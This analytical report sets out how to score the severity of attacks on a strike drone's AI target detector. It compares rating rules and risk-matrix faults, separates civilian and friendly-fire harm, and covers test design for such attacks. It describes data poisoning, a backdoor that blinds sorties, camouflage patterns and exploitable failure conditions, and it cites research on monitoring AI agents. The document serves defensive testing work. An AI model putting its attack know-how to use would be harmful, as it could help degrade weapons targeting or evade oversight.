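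The mission in that simulation still either succeeds or fails. It succeeds if the AI model's accuracy reaches a set threshold and enough of the system's parts deliver their services on time. With a threshold of 90%, for instance, the mission would still succeed after an attack that cut accuracy from 99% to 91%, but an attack that cut it from 91% to 89% would make the mission fail. The simulation models the contest between the two sides more realistically than Bryant's does, but it discards most of the information about how badly the AI performed.

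Adaptation can make a degrading attack more or less harmful over time. An enemy who learns that a painted pattern hides one launcher can paint the rest, and can move them on days when the drones are searching. The defender can retrain the detector or send a different sensor, much as the United States gave JDAM bombs better protection against jamming. A simulation with fixed error rates covers only one stage of this adaptation. An analyst can at least simulate the mission once with the pattern on a single launcher and again with it on all of them, then repeat both runs with the defender's likely remedy.

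## Assigning a severity category to a range of possible outcomes

Repeated simulation of an attack produces a spread of results. Under attack A, the general poisoning attack, the drone finds 12 of its 20 targets on average, but on about one sortie in 20 it finds at least 16, and about as often it finds 8 or fewer. A severity scale has room for only one level, so the team needs a rule for turning the spread into a rating. Existing standards and methods point to four possible rules:

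- Rate the average loss.
- Rate the worst credible outcome, meaning the most severe result that the team can reasonably expect.
- Rate the chance that the mission misses a stated requirement.
- Enter each level of outcome separately, with its own likelihood.

The choice matters most for attacks that have the same average. Attack C blinds the detector on one sortie in five and leaves the other four normal, which gives an average of 14.4 targets. A further attack, D, would give the same average by lowering the detection probability to 0.72 on every sortie while leaving the false-alarm probability at 0.01.

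The ratings below use the five impact levels of the Cyber Table Top. The guide gives no limits for error rates, so the ones used here are invented. A loss of under 5% scores 1, 5% to under 15% scores 2, 15% to under 30% scores 3, 30% to under 60% scores 4, and 60% or more scores 5. The calculations assume that the detector finds or misses each target independently, except on attack C's blind sorties.

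### The average loss

The drone normally finds 18 targets. Attack A reduces that number by a third, which scores 4, and attacks C and D each reduce it by a fifth, which scores 3.

Bryant's expected mission loss follows this rule. An average takes account of every outcome, and multiplying it by the number of sorties gives a good estimate of the total loss over a long campaign. In 100 sorties, attacks C and D each cause the unit to miss about 360 targets. If a missed target is still there the next day, the unit may care only about that total, in which case the two attacks deserve the same rating.

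The rule works badly when one particular sortie matters, because it hides the chance of a total loss. It also values every target equally unless the team adds weights, so five missed lorries count as much as five missed launchers. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent with a mean accuracy of 87% may be reliable on routine tasks and fail unpredictably on the complex ones that carry the most risk. Routine tasks are more common, so they dominate the average.

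### The worst credible outcome

MIL-STD-882E comes closest to this rule. Its severity table, which Thacker reproduces in a briefing on the standard, introduces each category with "could result in one or more of the following". A mishap that usually injures one person but could kill someone therefore belongs in the catastrophic category.

To apply the rule to the drone, the team has to define "credible". Suppose it counts a result as credible if the drone does that badly or worse on at least one sortie in 20. Compared with the usual 18 targets, the worst credible result is then 8 under attack A (a 56% loss, which scores 4), 11 under attack D (a 39% loss, which also scores 4) and none under attack C (a 100% loss, which scores 5).

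A possible severe result deserves attention when an adversary can choose the moment, as with attack C. The rule also needs less data than an average. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, note that the likelihood of machine-learning failures is hard to quantify. They suggest consulting specialists, assuming the worst case if necessary, and gaining experience through a limited first deployment.

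The answer depends heavily on how "credible" is defined. If attack C blinded one sortie in 50 instead of one in five, the worst credible result would change from no targets to 15. Bloomfield and colleagues allow analysts to leave out very unusual causes that are possible only in theory, if they justify doing so. For the drone, the team would have to justify using a cutoff of one in 20 rather than one in 100.

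The rule also ranks attacks on weapons poorly. Any false alarm that leads to a strike could kill a civilian, so every attack on a strike drone's detector could be rated catastrophic, as could the detector's ordinary errors. MIL-STD-882E distinguishes among these cases by assigning each mishap a probability level as well as a severity category.

The probability paired with a severity category has to be the probability of the outcome that the team rated. Under attack A, the drone finds 8 or fewer targets on about 6% of sorties. If a team rated this outcome but used the probability that the attack succeeds, the outcome would look about 18 times as likely as it is.

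### The chance of missing a requirement

A commander may need a certain number of targets for the next step of an operation. Perhaps a strike can stop an enemy brigade if the drone finds at least 16 of its vehicles, and can delay it if the drone finds at least 12. If the detector finds each target with probability p, the chance of finding at least k is

P(at least k) = sum, from i = k to 20, of (ways to choose i targets from 20) × p^i × (1 − p)^(20 − i)

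For attack C, the team applies the formula to a normal sortie and multiplies by 0.8, since a blind sortie always fails.

| | Average found | At least 16 | At least 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18 | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| Attack A | 12 | 5% | 60% |
| Attack C | 14.4 | 77% | 80% |
| Attack D | 14.4 | 30% | 92% |

Attack D is much worse than attack C if the mission needs 16 targets, but less harmful if it needs 12. Under attack D, most sorties find between 12 and 17 targets, which is usually enough for the lower requirement and too few for the higher one. Under attack C, the drone finds about 18 targets or none, so the requirement makes little difference. The ranking reverses when the requirement rises from 13 to 14 targets. The chance of finding at least 13 is 83% under attack D and 80% under attack C. The chance of finding at least 14 falls to 68% under attack D and stays at 80% under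 attack C.

Boston and colleagues call a system with a high average and high variance a liability, because its average looks acceptable while individual results are unpredictable. For the drone, this is true only under the lower requirement. Under the higher one, the steady result is not good enough, so a variable result gives the mission a better chance.

The Cyber Table Top implies something like this requirement rule, since its example table rates impact by how mission capable the system remains. The rule measures what the commander needs and gives testers a clear question to answer.

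However, with a requirement of 16 targets, it counts finding 15 as a failure and 16 as a success, though the sixteenth target may matter no more than the fifteenth. It also counts a sortie that finds 15 the same as one that finds none. The commander should set the requirement before anyone sees the results, because a team that can choose it afterward can choose the rating too. Reporting the result for two or three requirements would show whether the rating depends on the exact number.

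### A separate entry for each outcome

The team can also keep the range of outcomes instead of reducing it to one rating. In the table below, finding 16 or more targets counts as fully mission capable, and finding 5 or fewer counts as non-mission capable. The percentages assume that the attack has succeeded.

| Targets found | Impact | No attack | Attack A | Attack C | Attack D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
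| 16 to 20 | 1 | 96% | 5% | 77% | 30% |
| 12 to 15 | 3 | 4% | 54% | 3% | 62% |
| 6 to 11 | 4 | Under 0.1% | 40% | Under 0.1% | 8% |
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 0% | 0.2% | 20% | Under 0.1% |

This format immediately shows that only attack C has a substantial chance of complete failure. If each attack has a 40% chance of success, the team multiplies the percentages by 0.4. Attack C then has an 8% chance of leaving the drone non-mission capable, and attack A has a 16% chance of producing a result of 6 to 11 targets.

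Alberts and McEver assess each combination of probability and consequence separately. MIL-STD-882E can work the same way, because engineers can record several mishaps from one hazard and give each its own severity and probability. The Department of War's guide partly allows this. It gives each variant of an attack a separate row and allows analysts to record how the mission impact varies with the operational assumptions, but each row still gets only one impact number.

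If the team records possible outcomes as separate entries, the likelihood score already accounts for the probability of error, so the team must not also lower the consequence score for it. Separate entries can also hide a risk by dividing it up. For example, an 18% chance of finding 6 to 11 targets could become six entries, one for each number, with an average likelihood of 3%, and each might look minor. The team can prevent this by recording the chance of a given result or worse, such as "11 targets or fewer".

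The main drawback of scoring each outcome level separately is the extra work. An exercise with 50 attacks and four outcome levels needs 200 likelihoods, many of which nobody has measured. Separate entries are easiest to justify for attacks whose outcomes differ greatly, such as attack C, and for attacks that could kill people.

### The same attacks under different rules

The first three rules give the following impact scores. The row for a triggered sortie follows the earlier recommendation to count the adversary's decision to use a backdoor in the likelihood.

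| | Average loss | Worst credible outcome | Needs at least 16 | Needs at least 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Attack C, any sortie | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Attack C, triggered sortie | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attack D | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Analysts who agree about the detector's performance can still give Attack D any score from 2 to 5. If the attack is highly likely to succeed, those scores range from low to very high risk in the Cyber Table Top's matrix. Two programmes that follow the same guide could therefore reach opposite decisions about whether to test the attack.

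The drone gets a 2 for its worst credible outcome even when nobody attacks it, because it sometimes finds only 16 targets by chance. A team that uses this rule should also rate the unattacked system, or it will attribute chance results to the attack.

The chance of missing a requirement seems the best default for a mission score, provided the commander can state the requirement in advance. The average outcome suits routine flights whose results accumulate better. If a rare outcome would be intolerable, neither measure is enough, and the team should give that outcome its own entry.

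### Faults of risk matrices

After choosing an impact score, the team combines it with a likelihood score in a matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that this step can discard or distort much of the information in the scores.

One fault is that a single cell can contain very unequal risks. Suppose a team defines moderate likelihood as a 20% to 80% chance that the attack succeeds, and uses the average-loss limits for impact, where a 4 covers losses from 30% to 60%. An attack with moderate likelihood and an impact of 4 could have an expected loss of 6% (20% × 30%) or almost 48% (80% × 60%). The matrix gives both the same rating, although one expected loss is nearly eight times the other.

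Matrices can also reverse rankings. Suppose high likelihood starts at 80%.

| | Chance of success | Average loss if it succeeds | Expected loss | Rating in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted roof | 82% | 31% | 25% | High |
| Poisoned data | 78% | 58% | 45% | Moderate |

The poisoning attack is almost as likely to succeed and does nearly twice the damage, but it gets the lower rating because its likelihood is just below a boundary.

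Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when likely risks tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. Attacks on AI may often follow this pattern, because almost anyone can cover a vehicle with a printed sheet, but planting a backdoor that blinds a whole fleet takes access and skill.

Some reversals are defensible, because Cox's comparison uses expected loss, which gives no extra weight to total failure. This defence does not apply to the example above, in which the lower-rated attack is also the more damaging one.

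Later papers propose repairs. E. S. Levine's *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. Risks with equal expected loss then lie along straight diagonals, so the matrix's boundaries can follow them more closely. Each cell still combines unequal risks. If each level on both axes covers a threefold range, expected losses within a cell can differ by a factor of nine. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015) favours plotting risks on continuous scales where possible, which would place the painted roof and the poisoned data at their actual values.

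People disagree about where a risk belongs even when they have better scales. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), David Ball and John Watt asked people to rate hazards in public leisure activities. Ratings of the same hazard varied widely, even after long reflection. This is another reason to record the measured error rate next to the score, so that a later reader can see whether two teams disagreed about the detector's error rate or only about the severity category.

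The remaining fault is doing arithmetic on ordinal numbers, which give an order but not the distances between values. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) bases a risk index on the product of probability and severity. Multiplying them is sound if both are measured quantities, but if they are only labels from 1 to 5, the ranking of risks can depend on the choice of labels.

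Suppose a team scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. An attack with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 scores 5, and one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 2 scores 6. If the team numbers the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the products become 16 and 8, and the ranking reverses. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and J. Eric Bickel (2014) describe this dependence on arbitrary numbers in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*. In the Cyber Table Top, the team looks up the two scores in a matrix instead of multiplying them.

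Averaging ordinal scores is just as misleading. If a team averages attack C's impact over many sorties, using the levels in the table of separate entries, it gets about 1.9. That rounds to 2, the level for a drone that is nearly fully capable, which is wrong for both the normal sorties and the blind ones.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) uses ranks more cautiously. It ranks the groups that an AI system harms by severity, then combines that ranking with how often each group suffers a given type of harm to measure how concentrated the harm is. This measure could help a programme see who bears the harm, but not whether losing six targets is tolerable.

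### Mission failure, friendly fire and civilian harm

All the scores so far count only the targets that the drone finds. In the earlier example with ten weapons, attack A also raised the average number of wrong objects hit from 3.5 to 7.1. If half of the non-targets are civilian vehicles, 5% are friendly vehicles, and false alarms are spread evenly among them, the drone hits about 36 civilian and 4 friendly vehicles over ten sorties, compared with 18 and 2 without the attack. (These invented figures assume that nobody checks the alerts.)

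MIL-STD-882E covers strikes on the wrong object but mostly leaves out missed targets. The Department of War's guide directs testers towards attacks that could have significant consequences, such as loss of life or mission failure. But its example impact table has no column for deaths, injuries or strikes on the wrong object. A team may add one, but would still have to reduce all the columns to one impact number.

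Some US Army risk tables use a single scale, with mission failure, death and unacceptable collateral damage all in the catastrophic category. This is practical because a programme has one budget for fixing vulnerabilities and eventually needs one list of priorities. If a team rates mission outcome, casualties and collateral damage separately and then uses the most severe rating, a good mission result cannot cancel out a death.

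The three kinds of harm can move in opposite directions. Attack C reduces the average number of false alarms from 9.8 to 7.8 per sortie because a blind detector raises none. It makes the mission more likely to fail but strikes on the wrong objects less likely. If a team added the harms together, the lower risk of wrong strikes would make the attack look milder. Attack B, by contrast, lets more false alerts past the operator but leaves the number of targets found unchanged, so a mission score alone would rate it 1.

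The US Army's Patriot air defence system had a similar split in outcomes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its software classified aircraft and missiles with fixed rules, and nobody had attacked the software. According to the US Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar and killed its two crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

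The Patriot system scored extremely well on its mission. Its friendly fire rate was also low, at two aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties. But the board noted that with so many flights and batteries, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. Each shootdown was catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E. Averaging mission success and friendly fire into one score would have hidden the problem that most needed fixing.

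The incidents also show that the scores can affect each other. On 24 March, a US F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar, believing that an enemy radar was tracking the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. A team should record such a loss of air defence under the mission score and any deaths under the friendly-fire score, counting each only once.

Civilian harm needs its own score partly because it can be much larger in scale. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir, whose Maven system helped US forces strike more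 than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The role of AI is therefore unsettled, and nobody has reported an attack on the AI system.

A count of targets struck would barely change if one strike in 1,000 were mistaken. A MIL-STD-882E rating would include that strike, but the standard's severity table puts a mishap with even one death in the top category, so it does not distinguish between one dead child and 120. A civilian-harm score needs categories above that one, or it needs to use the expected number of deaths.

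US policy defines civilian harm more broadly than the severity table does. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, list displacement, loss of livelihood and loss of access to essential goods and services alongside death, injury and property damage. A strike that cuts off a town's water might cause little damage in dollars and still drive out its residents. DeLuca and Vega also warn that tactical success can lead to strategic failure if forces don't protect the civilian environment. This links civilian harm to the mission, but a score for a 24-hour drone mission covers too short a period to include strategic failure.

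Separate scores also let commanders weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, as the law of armed conflict requires. Combining them would fix that trade-off in advance. The scores also rely on different evidence. A drone's search results show how many launchers it misses, but estimating civilian deaths requires information about who lives nearby and which weapon the crew would use.

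Recovery measures also differ between false alarms and missed launchers. Hales reports that the Pentagon plan behind the 2023 change to MIL-STD-882E called for design features such as aborting a weapon after launch, making it safe and adjusting its explosive power. An abort can save civilians after somebody recognises a false alarm, but it cannot help find a launcher that the system missed.

The team should therefore record separate scores for mission failure, friendly fire and civilian harm, and never average them. If a programme needs one list of priorities, it can rank attacks by their highest score and still show all three. Commanders and political leaders, rather than analysts, would still need to reach some agreement on what counts as equally serious across the three scales.

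### Severity categories adapted to AI

Several authors have adapted military safety categories to AI. In *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) describe using part of MIL-STD-882E for machine-learning functions in work for the US Navy. This part of the standard combines severity with the software's degree of autonomy, instead of with a probability, to determine how much analysis and testing the software must undergo.

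This approach is attractive when nobody can estimate an error rate, but it cannot show the effect of an attack that changes only that rate. If an attack lowers the detection probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the possible harm and the software's autonomy stay the same, so the drone would need the same amount of testing as before.

Nagy and colleagues list people whom the system might hurt by mistake as stakeholders. Civilians and soldiers in the area who are not targets want to be safe, and the public wants assurance that weapons will not kill or injure friendly forces or noncombatants.

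Khlaaf recommends building AI risk assessments on system-level methods such as MIL-STD-882E, because techniques designed for random hardware failures do not suit design faults in software. In one example, a language model produces text whose bias disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. Khlaaf rates this as critical, which includes physical or mental injuries to multiple people and "consequential error to many individuals". This wording covers harm from wrong outputs while the system is still running, so it would also cover harm from a poisoned detector's errors.

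"Consequential" and "many" still have no numerical limits. Khlaaf's main safeguard is to define the operating conditions before rating a hazard. For the drone, this would mean rating its detector separately for open desert and a town, since the same false-alarm probability endangers more civilians in a town. The method does not cover how to estimate likelihood, and Khlaaf calls the probability of AI failures an open problem.

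According to Mutuel's 2024 briefing, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command was updating a regulation on software safety to cover AI. The office planned to adapt the criteria for the severity of effects, among other processes. The briefing has no new severity table, so it does not explain how to rate a change in error rate.

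A team can use system-theoretic process analysis to decide what to rate. The team first asks each group of stakeholders what they could lose, then maps who or what controls each part of the system, looks for unsafe control actions and works out what could cause them. An action can be unsafe because somebody or something omits it, takes it when it is harmful, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late.

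If the drone's detector misses a launcher, the launcher might not be struck, and a false alarm could lead to a strike on a bus. Either can happen when the detector is working within its specification, and the method covers hazards that arise without a component failure. Mutuel's stakeholders include commanders, aircrew, ground forces and noncombatants, so the method could produce separate entries for mission failure, friendly fire and civilian harm.

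Mutuel also wants to combine the risks of the equipment with the risks of using it in operations, though the team would still have to keep each stakeholder's losses separate in the combined assessment. Mutuel's list of topics for revision F of MIL-STD-882 includes both civilian harm and AI.

Boston and colleagues went further and rewrote the four MIL-STD-882E levels for failures of AI agents.

| Level | Definition for AI agents | Response |
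|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Compromises the integrity of the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
| 2, Critical | Gives materially incorrect results or misses significant findings | A person reviews the output before anyone relies on it |
| 3, Marginal | Gives degraded but usable results | Periodic checks of a sample |
| 4, Negligible | Has minimal effect on operations | Automatic handling, or none for now |

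These definitions describe wrong outputs much better than the original injury and cost thresholds. They also give the rating practical meaning by tying each level to a response. But they leave the boundary between levels 2 and 3 to judgement. For example, a drone that finds 14 of 20 targets gives degraded but usable results if the six it misses are lorries, but it misses significant findings if the six include the launchers.

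The definitions also drop the injury thresholds. Dropping them made sense for the test case, an agent that checks company accounts, but a military programme would have to put them back.

Boston and colleagues tested the method on 220 runs of an unfinished accounting agent with known faults. Monitoring programs produced 10,453 findings. The method assigned the 243 findings at level 2 to people for investigation and the 10,210 at level 3 to automatic tracking. The full method also uses probability and how widely a failure spreads, but the test used severity alone.

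The test showed that the levels can reduce the number of findings people have to review, but it did not show that the levels match the harm. Each monitor came with a suggested severity, so the ratings depended largely on which monitor had raised the finding. Of the 243 findings at level 2, 220 came from hidden files that the test software had counted as missing documents. The monitors also could not distinguish runs with planted accounting errors from clean ones, because the agent's other faults masked the planted errors.

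## How much test evidence a consequence score needs

The impact scores for attacks A, C and D were calculated as if the team knew the detector's error rates exactly. Testers have to estimate those rates from a limited number of trials, and a small test can easily miss a real change or show one that is only due to chance.

### How many trials

The simplest test counts errors in two groups of trials, one with the attack and one without. The testers first choose how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed. A test with 80% power has an 80% chance of noticing a real change of a stated size. If the error rate is p without the attack and q with it, the number of trials in each group must be about

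n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, testers need about 1,060 trials with the attack and as many without. The last column of the table gives the number of drone sorties needed to supply those trials, assuming 20 targets and 980 non-targets per sortie.

| Change | Trials in each group | Sorties in each group |
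|---|---|---|
| Misses rise from 10% to 30% | 60 | 3 |
| Misses rise from 10% to 20% | 200 | 10 |
| Misses rise from 10% to 15% | 680 | 34 |
| Misses rise from 5% to 8% | 1,060 | 53 |
| False alarms rise from 1% to 3% | 770 | 1 |
| False alarms rise from 1% to 2% | 2,320 | 3 |

An increase in misses takes many more sorties to detect than an increase in false alarms because targets are rare. If the team cares only about launchers, and each sortie has five, it needs 212 sorties in each group to detect the rise in the miss rate from 5% to 8%.

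A test of 300 trials with no errors does not rule out a true error rate of 1%, because a system with that rate would still produce no errors in 300 trials about 5% of the time. After n trials with no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. MIL-STD-882E defines an "improbable" mishap as one with a probability below one in a million, so showing that a mishap is improbable would take about three million trials with no errors.

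All these figures assume independent trials, which successive video frames of one vehicle are not. With m frames of each vehicle and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, N frames are worth only

N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent trials. If a drone films 20 vehicles for 50 frames each and ρ is 0.5, its 1,000 frames are worth about 39 trials. Woo and Lee's 7,351 frames showed three cars, so they are much better evidence about those cars than about cars in general.

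### Images, simulations and live trials

Image sets are the cheapest source for the numbers in the table. For example, Becker and colleagues used 5,000 photographs. Testers can also run each image twice, with and without the attack, which removes differences between scenes. If the attack raises misses from 5% to 8% and never turns a miss into a detection, about 260 pairs are enough. If it adds misses in 4% of images and removes them in 1%, testers need about 430.

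Test sets usually contain few examples of rare targets. According to the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook, developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their data for testing. If 5% of a collection of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, that leaves 50 to 150 launchers for testing. Even with paired runs, 50 would be far too few to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15%, and 150 would be barely enough.

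Some of those images also have to be kept secret from the developers. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 calls for an independent test set that shares no examples with the other data and includes new kinds of examples. Otherwise developers could tune the model to the test, and its measured error rate would be too low.

Simulation can generate as many trials as the computers allow, again in pairs, but more runs do not reduce the errors in its inputs. Live trials capture glare, vibration and tired operators, but they are scarce. The ground-launched small-diameter bomb had 19 test firings, and even if all 19 had hit, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. Testers can also seldom pair live trials exactly, because the light changes between flights. A few sorties can still confirm a large effect, such as a fall in detection from 0.90 to 0.70, and show whether the results of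 the image tests hold outdoors.

### Average and worst-case performance

Testers traditionally use designed experiments to reduce the number of trials. They measure performance at a few combinations of conditions and estimate the values in between. This works for an aircraft because its performance mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know where it doesn't, for example near the speed of sound.

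The February 2025 guidebook warns that machine-learning models often lack both properties. Their errors may follow no predictable statistical distribution, and small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output. No theory predicts where these sudden changes will occur, and they can be scattered through ordinary conditions instead of at the extremes. Because designed experiments assume a smooth response between tested points, they tend to overestimate the model's predictability and miss its worst behaviour.

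Suppose a team tests the drone's detector with the sun at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees above the horizon and measures a detection probability of about 0.90 each time. The sun's height could still matter, because glare from one kind of roof might cut detection to 0.10 between 47 and 53 degrees, where nobody tested. If the sun's height varied evenly from 20 to 80 degrees, the average detection probability would then be about 0.82.

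Flights at random times would estimate that average correctly, because about a tenth of them would fall within the bad band. But the average would not reveal the band, and an enemy who knew about it could move launchers only when the sun was at that height. Random trials are also inefficient for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs in 0.1% of conditions, 300 random trials have only a 26% chance of including it.

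### Searching for failures

Search-based adversarial testing uses the result of each trial to choose the next one. In a simulator, a program might start with an ordinary scene containing a launcher and record the detector's confidence score. It then changes the sun's height, the drone's altitude or the launcher's paint, keeps the changes that lower the score, and builds on them until the detector misses the launcher. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems includes automated searches for outliers among its recommended methods, because testers cannot know how a model they can't look inside will perform in untested scenarios. The guidebook notes that the tools for automating search-based testing all assume that testers have an accredited simulation, one that an authority has approved for the purpose.

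The share of errors in such a search does not estimate the error rate in use, because the search steers towards errors. A search that finds 200 misses in 500 scenes has a miss rate of 40%, but the rate in use depends on how often the detector meets the conditions that cause misses. Suppose it misses 90% of launchers in the conditions the search found and 10% elsewhere. If those conditions cover 1% of ordinary flights, the overall miss rate on those flights is 10.8%. If the enemy can create them around every launcher, the miss rate is 90%.

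Picking the scene with the worst result also exaggerates its error rate. If a detector has a true detection probability of 0.90 in each of 100 scenes and is tested ten times in each, there is a 72% chance that it will miss at least four of the ten targets in at least one scene. That scene would appear to have a detection probability of 0.60 or less, as bad as under attack A, even though it is no harder than the others. Testers should therefore run new trials in the worst scenes and use only those trials to estimate the error rate there.

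A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because it may have covered the wrong cases. According to the guidebook, mathematical proof methods can sometimes establish a limit on how bad a trained model's errors can be. Where they can't, the assessment team has to rely on how thorough the search was, which is hard to express as a probability.

### From an error rate to a range of categories

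An estimated error rate has an interval, and the consequence score should have one too. Suppose a drone must find at least 12 of 20 targets for its mission to succeed, and its detector finds 70% of the targets in a test under attack. The table gives 95% intervals for the detection probability and the chance of meeting the requirement at each end of the interval. The impact scores apply the invented limits from the comparison of scoring rules to the share of the usual chance of success that the attack removes.

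| Targets in the test | Interval for detection probability | Chance of finding at least 12 | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.575 to 0.801 | 50% to 99% | 1 to 4 |
| 600 | 0.662 to 0.735 | 80% to 94% | 2 to 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.683 to 0.716 | 85% to 92% | 2 |

All three tests give a best estimate of 2. A test with 60 targets is enough to show that detection fell from 0.90, but the attack could still be nearly harmless or halve the chance of success. A score of 2 alone would not show this uncertainty, so the team should report "2, range 1 to 4". Narrowing the range to one category takes 150 sorties under attack.

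More trials are worth flying when the two ends of the score range would lead to different decisions. If the programme would fix the fault at any score from 2 to 4, narrowing the range to 2 to 3 would not change the decision. The interval also covers only chance variation in the test. Correlated errors or unrepresentative test conditions would make the true range wider.

### Pooling simulated and live trials

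Since live trials are scarce, a team will want to combine them with simulated ones. Manual 5000.101 tells test organisations to make the most of all relevant data, including simulation results and tests by contractors. Bayesian pooling is a standard way to do this. It treats the simulation as earlier evidence, with a weight w between 0 and 1 for how far the team trusts it:

estimate = (w × simulated targets found + live targets found) ÷ (w × simulated targets + live targets)

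Suppose the detector finds 800 of 1,000 targets in a simulated attack but only 12 of 20 in live trials.

| Weight | The simulation counts as | Estimated detection probability | Chance of finding at least 12 | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 targets | 0.80 | 99% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 targets | 0.77 | 97% | 1 |
| 0.02 | 20 targets | 0.70 | 89% | 2 |
| 0 | No targets | 0.60 | 60% | 4 |

The same data support an impact of 1, 2 or 4, depending on how much weight the simulation results get. At full weight, they leave the 20 live targets with little effect on the score. The live results are at least a reason to question the simulation's 0.80, because if it were right, the drone would find 12 or fewer of 20 targets only about 3% of the time.

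The weight given to simulation results should depend on how well the simulation has predicted live results in similar conditions. The February 2025 guidebook gives several reasons for caution when simulating systems that use machine learning. A machine-learning model may react to details that no human would notice and that the simulation leaves out, or to small errors in the timing of sensor data. A simulation that doesn't run the system's actual software on its intended processors may miss important failures. Live data usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest, and no statistical method can validate a simulation for conditions that have no live data and in which the model may behave erratically. When the guidebook appeared, the department had not published any procedures for validating machine-learning models.

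Validation on normal flights is not enough to justify a high weight for an attack. A simulation can reproduce ordinary lorries well and still get the effect of a printed pattern wrong in bright sun, where Woo and Lee found the effect could be much weaker. The live trials should therefore include the attack itself, in the conditions where the simulation seems most doubtful. If the team cannot agree on a weight, it can report the impact at both a low and a high weight.

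### Checking predicted scores against tests

The US think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance, so even a precise error rate may be a poor predictor of mission outcomes. A programme can check its scores only if the team writes down a prediction before the test, such as "detection falls to 0.70, and the drone meets its requirement on 89% of missions".

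Five live missions under attack could refute that prediction. If it were right, two or fewer would succeed only about 1% of the time. Four successes would fit the prediction, but they would also fit a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Mission results alone can therefore refute a prediction more easily than they can confirm it.

Records of the steps in between are more informative, because each mission has 20 targets but only one outcome. Under Manual 5000.101, operational testers collect data on how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it performs unintended ones, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. For the drone, testers could add which targets the detector missed, which false alerts the operator rejected and what the weapons hit. If the mission fails more often than predicted, testers can use these records to determine whether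 the detector, operator or weapon caused the difference.

Testing also favours high-scoring attacks, because the manual uses mission-based risk assessments to set the scope of tests. A team that underestimates an attack may therefore never find out. Testing a few randomly chosen low-scoring attacks would show how often teams underestimate them. AFACPO's *MPM Update*, a note on an acquisition process model, describes a framework that links these risk assessments with mission-focused cyber tests during development. The framework is based on a newer manual, DoWM 5000.103, and would be a natural place to record predictions alongside test results.

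The Pentagon office that oversees operational testing has less capacity for such checks than it had in early 2025. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered a cut to 30 civilian positions, citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists figures that add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The cyber assessment programme fell from 10 positions to 5, then rose to 9.

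The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The office was still analysing its workload in June 2026.

Coverage is thinnest for weapons that the services buy quickly. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the oversight list in February 2026 held only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual acquisition steps. Outsiders can also see less of the test results. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the testing office has removed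 all its public reports from its website and that members of Congress have demanded an explanation. POGO, a watchdog group, has archived annual reports and oversight lists.

### Rescoring after updates

A consequence score applies to the version of the model that the testers used. Retraining a model can change its error rates, even on the same data, because training involves chance. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can change them too. Manual 5000.101 requires testing to keep pace with the model's updates and to continue after the system enters service.

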